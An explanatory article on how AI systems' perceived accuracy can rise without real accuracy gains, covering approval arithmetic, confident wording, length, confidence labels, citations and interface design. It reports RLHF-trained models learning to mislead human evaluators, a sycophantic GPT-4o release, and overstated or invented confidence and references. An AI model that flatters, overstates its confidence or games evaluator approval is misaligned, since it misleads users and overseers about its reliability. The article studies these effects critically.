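# Tuning AI models to seem more accurate without making them more accurate

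## What is the difference between being accurate and seeming accurate?

An AI system is accurate to the extent that its answers are correct, and seems accurate to the extent that people believe them. The two usually go together, because people notice many mistakes, but a developer can change one without changing the other. For example, if a company trains a language model (a system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) to write in a more confident tone, users may think it makes fewer mistakes when it makes as many as before. Redesigning the interface around the same model can have the same effect. An apparent gain is a rise in people's belief in a system's answers that is not matched by an improvement in the answers.

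Apparent gains matter because many decisions about AI depend on how good it seems. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by asking people which one they prefer, and users rely on their own impressions to decide whether to check an answer.

### Terms

Accuracy here means the share of a system's answers that are correct by an independent standard, usually an answer key made without relying on the people whose judgement is under study. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such standards. For questions about long reading passages, three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answers. For programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. The people whose judgement was under study had three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

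A model's measured accuracy depends on which questions it is asked and how, so a claim that its accuracy did not change applies only to a specific test. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model that differed only in their standing instructions. For example, one version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and another to side with the user. On neutral exam questions, all four got 53 to 54% right. On a different set of questions, where the questioner kept pressing for a wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 82%.

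Perceived accuracy is how accurate people think the system is. Some researchers measure it as a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Others ask people to accept or reject each answer. The approval rate is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that people accept as correct. Wen and colleagues asked for a probability on a five-step scale and counted anything above 50% as approval. The probability people give can rise without changing the approval rate, for example when their confidence goes from 75% to 100%.

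The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines two related terms from research on how people use AI advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection. One common kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict what people will like. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers seldom reward human approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists both "are the answers correct" and "do users like them"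 among the company's considerations. But where correctness is hard to check, developers have to rely on people's judgement instead, and training can then improve whatever leads people to judge an answer favourably.

### The arithmetic of approval

Every answer that people accept is either right or wrong. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *T* the share of its correct answers that people accept, and *F* the false acceptance rate. Then

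approval = a·T + (1 − a)·F

This is simply the law of total probability, so it holds for any system and any group of people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for the case where an AI model does the grading, and the algebra is the same when people do. It helps to rearrange it:

approval = F + a·(T − F)

The difference *T* − *F*, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Ordinary people score above 0 in at least some settings. For example, participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated genuine answers as clearly more accurate than fabricated ones. But approval depends on *T* and *F* as well as on accuracy, so with *a* fixed, it goes up whenever *T* or *F*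 does.

Here is an invented example. A system gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct both before and after its developer tunes it.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accept (of 700) | 630 | 665 |
| Wrong answers that people accept (of 300) | 120 | 195 |
| Approval rate | 75% | 86% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 16% | 23% |

*T* has risen from 90% to 95% and *F* from 40% to 65%. Approval is up eleven points, but the system answers no more questions correctly than before. Of the 110 answers that people newly accept, 75 are wrong.

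A user who acts on every answer that seems right will now act on 195 wrong answers instead of 120, but also on 35 correct answers they would otherwise have ignored. The user is better off only if acting on a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as acting on a correct one does good (35 more correct answers divided by 75 more wrong ones).

Anyone who knows *T* and *F* can run the formula backwards and recover accuracy from approval:

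a = (approval − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues build on it. With the old error rates and the old approval rate, it gives (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.50, which is the true 70%. The correction can fail when an evaluator measures *T* and *F* once and keeps using them. With the new approval rate of 86% and the old *T* and *F*, the formula returns an accuracy of 92%, so a method meant to remove bias shows a 22-point improvement that never happened. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real instance among AI graders. On a set of biology questions, reusing one set of error rates for two models produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

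### Accuracy unchanged, lower, or higher by less

Accuracy did not change in the example, but it can. In the table below, only accuracy varies, and the acceptance rates stay at their levels after the tuning (95% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones).

| | Accuracy | Approval | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 75% | 16% |
| After, accuracy unchanged | 70% | 86% | 23% |
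| After, accuracy lower | 60% | 83% | 31% |
| After, accuracy higher by less | 74% | 87% | 19% |

A system can become much less accurate while approval of it rises. At these acceptance rates, accuracy would have to drop to one in three before approval fell back to the original 75%.

The last row is probably the hardest to deal with in practice, because the developer can truthfully report progress. Accuracy rose by four points, but approval rose by twelve, and the answers that people accept are wrong more often than before. If *T* and *F* stay the same, a one-point rise in accuracy raises approval by *T* − *F* points, which can never be more than one. So when approval rises by more than accuracy does, people have become more willing to accept true answers, false answers, or both.

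That readiness can increase even if the developer hasn't made any mistake more convincing. When a developer fixes a model's obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot, so the false acceptance rate goes up. To compare two versions of their model fairly, Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong.

Their results fall under "unchanged" and "higher by less" because approval rose by 6 to 14 points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. The evidence for the "lower" case in Naveed and Fain is indirect. Their participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, including the one whose accuracy dropped to 9% under pressure. But they gave those ratings after discussing policy questions such as a four-day working week. The accuracy figures come from separate tests, so no participant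 chose a wrong answer over a right one.

### Intent, and the case for raising trust

This can happen without anyone wanting to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", and they produced it with a standard training method. A designer who tries out two tones of voice and keeps the one that users rate higher is selecting for acceptance, whatever the designer intends. The model doesn't need to have an aim either, because training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025, it described the behaviour as unintended, and its trials with users had looked good. Intent matters for blame, but it doesn't change *a*, *T* or *F*, or the position of a user holding 195 wrong answers.

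Raising perceived accuracy is not wrong in itself, because people also underrate AI systems and then reject good answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take up correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error was more common. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that trust in chatbots was associated with better results when the chatbot was right and worse results when it was wrong.

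A change is clearly an improvement if it raises *T* and leaves *F* alone. If the tuning in the example had led people to accept the 35 extra correct answers and no extra wrong ones, approval would have risen to 78.5% and the wrong share of accepted answers would have fallen slightly, to 15%. A change that raises both can still be worth making if the system is very good and people distrust it. Suppose a system gets 980 answers in 1,000 right. If people go from accepting 70% of its correct answers to accepting 80%, and from accepting 30% of its wrong answers to accepting 50%, they accept 98 more correct answers and 4 more wrong ones. Most users would want that trade. But a developer needs to know the system's accuracy before using this argument to justify a rise in trust.

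### What "obscuring system behaviour" means

Tuning obscures a system's behaviour when users' approval, complaints and satisfaction no longer reflect its errors. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because the wrong answers are still visible but fewer people recognise them as wrong.

In the example, people reject 180 of the 300 wrong answers before the tuning and 105 after it. If complaints come from people who have noticed a mistake, complaints about mistakes will drop by about 40%. The company will see fewer complaints and higher approval, even though the system is wrong as often as before. Approval also becomes less sensitive to later changes in accuracy. A ten-point change in accuracy would have moved approval by five points before the tuning, but moves it by only three afterwards. If T − F reached zero, changes in accuracy would not affect approval at all.

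Users' reactions were a weak signal to start with. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model annotate 100,000 conversations that people held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It found failures in about 63,000 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. A monitoring system that relied on complaints, corrections and bad temper would have caught 12%. "Failure" here includes replies that miss what the user was after, as well as wrong answers. Most of the conversations also consisted of a single request, after which a user who leaves in silence looks the same whether satisfied or not. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible in this way. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single requests again, the failure rate dropped from 42% to under 10%. The annotator still classed the great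 majority of the remaining failures as invisible, though no real user was present to react.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn over time which AI systems to believe, using short reasoning questions and assistants that had been either always right or always wrong in earlier conversations. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned the difference. The reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without the correct answers, they did not learn it. The unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, with no dependable difference between the two. The assistants were told to be as persuasive as possible, so the test was harsher than everyday use. But people mostly ask an AI system about things they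 do not already know, and they often don't find out the right answer afterwards.

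## What makes people believe that an answer is correct?

People who know a subject can compare an AI system's answer with what they know. Everyone else can often judge it only by how long it is, how well it reads and how sure it sounds. A developer can change any of these without making the answer more accurate.

### Judging an answer without checking it

Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were in this position. Many of them answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from school to professional level. For each question, they read a language model's answer and explanation, estimated the probability that the answer was right, and then chose their own answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.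 Random guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. So the participants knew a little, but less than the model, which got only about half of all the questions right.

Outside a laboratory, people can look things up, but not everyone does. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* had fact-checking tools available, but only some always checked the chatbot's answers, and others never did.

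It is reasonable to judge a person's answer by its length and tone, because someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, and people who are often wrong have a reason to hedge. These cues are much less reliable when a language model wrote the answer, because a model can write a hundred confident words in support of any answer. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that this is partly because a model produces text piece by piece, with each piece fitting what came before, so once it has given an answer, it may go on to write whatever best supports that answer. They didn't test this explanation.

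### Expressed certainty and length

To test whether wording alone changes belief, researchers have to keep the answer the same and vary the text around it. Steyvers and colleagues did this with 179 of their 301 participants. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave short answers to trivia questions.

The researchers had each model present each answer in nine versions, combining three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of certainty. Each participant rated 40 answers and saw each question only once, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in every version.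 Answers labeled "sure" were therefore right about as often as those labeled "not sure".

Participants rated "somewhat sure" answers as more likely to be correct than "not sure" ones, and "sure" answers as more likely still, whichever model had written them. The evidence for both differences was very strong, with Bayes factors above 100. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. Participants also believed long explanations more than short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and short ones more than bare statements (Bayes factor above 100).

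Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the longer explanations, which suggests the explanations didn't contain useful evidence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the data fit "no difference" about four times better than "a difference". But the extra length did make them more confident in the model. If people accept whatever they think is probably right, this added confidence raises *T* and *F* together, which produces an apparent gain.

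Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a shortcut. They connect it to older psychology research on why longer messages persuade, and to a study of peer review in which people found longer reviews more informative even when the content was the same.

The result for certainty is a little harder to interpret than the one for length, because a model told to sound unsure gave reasons for doubt as well as adding doubtful phrases. One short explanation, for a physics question about two colliding carts, ended by naming a different option as the correct one. Some of the drop in belief must therefore come from the content of the explanations as well as from how sure they sounded.

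Confident wording can also make people suspicious. In an experiment with 24 participants at Aalborg University, people rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source of information. But some grew suspicious when it seemed too confident, especially when it couldn't back up its answer, and some found it more honest when it admitted that it wasn't sure. So even if confident wording raises trust on average, it can lower some people's trust. The participants could also see Google's top search result, and many trusted that more than the chatbot even when the two gave the same answer.

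### Fluency

Fluency is harder to isolate than length, because text that reads well is often also fuller and friendlier. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The users may still have noticed the errors. The two systems differed in both style and correctness, so the ratings would also be equal if one system's errors lowered its rating as much as its eloquence raised it. Either way, a developer choosing between these two systems by user rating would have no reason to prefer the one that was right.

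A conversational manner also seems to make people more likely to believe an answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was wrong. But a pleasant tone does not always make people easier to mislead. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and the help of a chatbot that was occasionally wrong. Participants with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its errors than those with a neutral one. Tone includes several things, such as conversational style and politeness, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

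### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A model's wording might mislead people less if it reflected the model's internal confidence in its answer. When a model picks one of four options, it assigns a probability to each, and the probability of the chosen option is a measure of this confidence. For the trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

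The other 122 participants read ordinary explanations, which the model wrote without instructions about certainty or length. The researchers then compared people's confidence in the answers with the model's confidence in two ways.

The first comparison gives the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped the answers by confidence and took the difference between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. For example, if people give 90% to a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 0.30. The researchers then averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

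The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each is scored on how often they give a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
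|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because people overestimated the models. GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 0.02 but the largest discrimination gap, at 0.19, against 0.16 and 0.14 for the others. People were almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o mini but had little idea which of its answers were wrong. An evaluator who checks only whether users' overall level of trust is about right would miss this.

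The calibration errors may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers selected questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, which made the set harder than a random sample. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the ones in the experiment, so a participant with an accurate general impression of the model would have overrated it here. But question selection can't explain all of the error, because PaLM2 did about as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full collection (51%), and people's calibration error was largest for PaLM2.

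### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people respond to expressed certainty, a developer could make a model express certainty only when it is justified. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

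The last column of the table has the results. The calibration gap fell to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for PaLM2, and for GPT-4o mini people were better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by a third to two thirds. The models' answers didn't change, so all of the improvement came from wording.

The researchers picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the choice doesn't seem to matter much. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all possible cut-offs gave a calibration error of 0.203 and a discrimination score of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. In a further experiment, 81 other people read explanations that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the gains were similar. Nobody tested how people respond to an assistant that always matches its wording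 to its confidence. Every participant saw "sure" used for both good and bad answers. Regular users of a consistent assistant might learn to rely more on its wording, which could make the benefit larger.

Participants were better at judging the model's answers when the wording matched its confidence, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. In everyday use, a doubtful answer could at least prompt someone to look elsewhere.

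Conversely, a model that writes "I am sure" before every answer will probably get more of its answers accepted, both right and wrong. If the wording instead matches the model's confidence, the difference between *T* and *F* widens, but the model sounds unsure more often, and approval may well fall as a result. A developer who looks only at approval could then conclude that the better version is worse.

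### Having any answer at all

All of these experiments compare one way of presenting an answer with another. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) instead compares having an AI answer with having none. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. This avoids a problem with many studies of reliance on AI, where the advice is good enough that following it is sensible.

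The control group had no AI system, so the experiments measure the effect of having an answer available but don't isolate the effect of any feature of its wording. The model had instructions to answer briefly, so it could at least persuade people without long explanations.

In one experiment, participants without AI left a question blank or wrote something like "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the model. Across the groups that were not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, the average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it, although the people with AI were right far less often.

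The number of correct answers fell too, so filling in blanks with wrong answers can't explain all of this. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so many participants with AI must have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. They may have dropped an answer they remembered, or skipped a web search that people without AI carried out. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked things up. Either way, the result is unusual, because people typically give other people's advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way towards it, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out.

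The questions were also unusual because the model got nearly all of them wrong, and the participants had no particular reason to suspect this. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right, in which case giving it up would often be the better choice.

### Expertise, payment and feedback

If only ignorance or laziness caused these effects, knowledge and incentives should remove them. The evidence on knowledge is thin. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic and compared those who expected to get more than half of the questions right with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5, the more confident group scored 0.600 on discrimination and the less confident group 0.579, with no good evidence of a real difference. The groups' calibration errors were almost identical, and the results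 for PaLM2 were similar. But expecting to do well on a topic is different from knowing it. Experts can check an answer in their field against what they know, so they should depend less on its wording.

Paying people for correct answers helps, but only a little. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and changed nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically, like the summary at the top of a search page, so everyone in the AI groups saw it. The results were as follows, with the wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

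| | Correct | "I don't know" or blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, payment | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Payment doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answer, but they still did only about half as well as people who had no AI. In the two experiments where people saw advice only if they asked for it, payment also made them ask less often. In one, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. So people can partly resist the advice when they have a reason to.

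The paid participants who saw the AI's answer should have said "I don't know" far more often. Under these rules, it pays to answer only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. They attempted 93% of the questions and got about 15% of those right, which works out at a loss of 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for paid participants without AI. The stakes were small, and larger ones might change behaviour more. The researchers had expected AI access to weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" responses, but it didn't. Access to AI cut these responses by about as many percentage points with payment as without.

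Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern.

Feedback looks more promising, since participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned which assistant to believe by seeing the correct answers. Some work provides that feedback naturally. A programmer who runs code soon finds out whether it works, though only for the cases that come up. Practice alone is unlikely to help someone who asks about a historical date or a drug interaction, because a wrong answer that causes no visible trouble feels the same as a right one.

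### Newer models

The models that Steyvers and colleagues used are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Marcoccia and colleagues found the same with their film questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

The calibration gap will have changed as a result. Suppose a reader gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. The reader's confidence is 25 points too high for a model that is right 55% of the time, but 5 points too low for one that is right 85% of the time, even though the reader's judgment hasn't improved. So we can't infer from the 2024 figures how much people overrate today's models.

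Length and expressed certainty affect how readers judge an answer, and there is no obvious reason why a better model would change that. A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct still can't tell which ones are wrong. With a more accurate model, this causes problems less often, but people also have fewer mistakes to learn from.

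## Can the interface make an unchanged model seem more accurate?

Designers can change how accurate a model seems by changing only the interface, not the model or the text it writes. They can add a confidence label or a row of source links, make the text appear line by line as in a chat, or change which of the model's outputs users see.

### Two assistants that were right equally often

Many AI systems score each item and act on those that score above a cut-off, called the decision threshold. Suppose an assistant looks for meeting requests in an inbox with 10 requests and 10 other emails. With a strict threshold, it highlights 4 of the requests and 1 of the other emails. With a loose one, it highlights 8 of the requests and 5 of the others. It is right about 13 of the 20 emails either way, but the mistakes the user sees are mostly missed requests with the strict threshold and mostly wrong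 highlights with the loose one.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether people would judge two such products equally accurate. The researchers built a copy of Microsoft Outlook's inbox with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut with the date and time already filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the details by hand.

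Each participant handled 20 emails using one of two versions of the system. The researchers designed both versions to be right on 10 of the 20, but one made few misses and the other made few false alarms. They chose 50% accuracy because they wanted the system to disappoint, and people in a pretest had expected about 75%. They recruited 400 people and kept the 325 who passed an attention check.

| | Few misses | Few false alarms |
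|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails wrongly highlighted | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Share of requests found (recall) | 71% | 38% |
| Share of highlights that were right (precision) | 38% | 71% |
| **Perceived accuracy (0 to 10)** | **7.09** | **5.75** |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

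Each point on the perceived accuracy scale stood for ten percentage points, so people rated the first version about 71% accurate and the second about 58%. Before the task, both groups had expected about 75%. Acceptance is the average of five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant or recommend it.

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. Practitioners commonly believed that false alarms annoy users and that misses do less harm because users don't see them. The researchers think the result arose because the two mistakes take different amounts of effort to correct. A user can glance at a wrong highlight and ignore it, but after a miss they have to read the email carefully and type in the meeting. The researchers did not vary this effort to test their explanation, and they expect the balance to differ in other applications. For example, users of a film recommender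 probably won't notice when it leaves out a good film, but they will see a bad recommendation.

Two other explanations are consistent with the table. The first inbox contained 7 real requests and the second 13, so the two versions differed in more than their threshold. People with the second version had to enter eight meetings by hand instead of two, and the extra work alone may have lowered their ratings. The question was also ambiguous. The top of the scale read "Always correctly detects meeting", and someone who took this to mean "finds the meetings" would have been right to rate the first version higher, since it found 71% of them, against 38% for the second.

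So the apparent gain in accuracy may have come with a real gain in usefulness. A miss and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, but the participants had good reason to consider one worse than the other. An evaluator can see this by reporting the two error rates separately, but not from "50% accurate" or the users' ratings alone.

### Telling users what to expect

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried three ways of preparing people for the assistant's mistakes. The first was a half-filled gauge that showed the accuracy as 50%. The second was a short explanation with four example sentences and the assistant's decision about each. The third was a slider that let people choose fewer or more detections.

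In a preliminary study with 116 people, those who saw the gauge, which showed the assistant's true accuracy of 50%, still expected it to be 68% accurate on average, compared with 79% among those who didn't see the gauge.

In the main experiment, preparation did not clearly change acceptance of the version with few misses, which had roughly met expectations anyway. For the version with few false alarms, average acceptance was 5.23 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 4.56 among those who had seen none. Acceptance of this version fell over the task by 0.81 points among people with no preparation, 0.17 among those who had used the slider and 0.29 among those who had seen the gauge, though the evidence for the gauge was weak. These groups had only 16 to 23 people each. The assistant's accuracy was the same throughout, and preparation didn't noticeably change how well or how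 fast people did the task.

The gauge and the slider had similar effects on acceptance. The gauge showed people a true and unflattering number, so honesty about a weak system does not have to make people reject it. People were told the slider gave them control, but the researchers had fixed each version's mistakes in advance, so moving it apparently changed nothing in the task that followed. If so, a false sense of control made people more forgiving.

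### Confidence labels

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence label on each answer could help a user decide which answers to doubt, if the labels show lower confidence on the wrong ones.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and some a wrong one. Most also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

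On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. A meaningless label therefore affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start the drug at five times the recommended dose. The researchers found no sign that the label worked differently on right and wrong answers, so it would tend to raise *T* and *F* together.

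The effects were small, and the label no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell further after a high-confidence label than after a low-confidence one, so a developer that overstates confidence may lose users' trust if they find out.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, compared confidence labels that matched the correctness of the advice with labels that contradicted it. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI system's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to half of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

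Eight puzzles had labels that the researchers call calibrated, meaning high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. Seven had miscalibrated labels, which reversed this, and the remaining five were labeled "medium". Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated labels. With miscalibrated labels it rose by 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from no gain.

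Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake as odds ratios. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. It was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Conservatism bias is how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by how often they switched. It was 0.54 with calibrated labels, so people switched more often than not, but 6.29 with miscalibrated labels, so they mostly ignored right advice.

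The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit the advice. But participants who simply followed the label would have shown the same pattern, because wrong advice always had "low" beside it when the label was calibrated and "high" when it was miscalibrated. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Every participant got the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with calibrated labels may have been easier or harder than the others.

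Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Advice labeled high-confidence scored 2.48, and advice labeled low-confidence scored 1.87. The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated labels was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who chose labels by user rating would therefore be tempted to label everything "high confidence".

Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that people could make better decisions when an AI system appeared more confident than it was, because people don't interpret probabilities well. Like any rise in trust, overstated confidence is more likely to help when people underrate the system.

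People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A perfectly calibrated label would have discouraged this person from checking just as much as a badly calibrated one.

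### Citations as a sign of quality

A source link lets readers check an answer, but it also makes the answer look researched. Readers may not open the link, so it can raise their trust even if it is broken.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it. Trust increased with no detectable difference between valid references and those that were invented or had broken links. However, the increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

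Other additions to the same text changed how much people trusted it. People trusted an answer more when they were told that 65 to 95% of users had found it helpful than when they were told 5 to 35%, although Li and Aral had drawn these percentages at random. Highlighting that showed how certain the model was about each passage lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Li and Aral did not test whether the highlighting helped people find errors. These results give developers who care about trust ratings a reason to add references and popularity figures and to leave out uncertainty highlighting.

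Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant search results, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

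Here, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment, the quality of the links made a difference. When people had inspected the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. One possible reason is that a link taken from someone else's question can be obviously out of place, while an invented reference can be made to fit the topic.

Votes on real questions show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes in which people chose between two AI answers to their own question, both usually based on web searches. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association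 with votes. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have won for other reasons, but they show little sign that voters penalised links that failed to support the answer.

That would make sense if few people look at the links. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants inspected the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, even though moving the mouse over a link counted as inspecting it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over and clicked on links most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots, including some with poor references.

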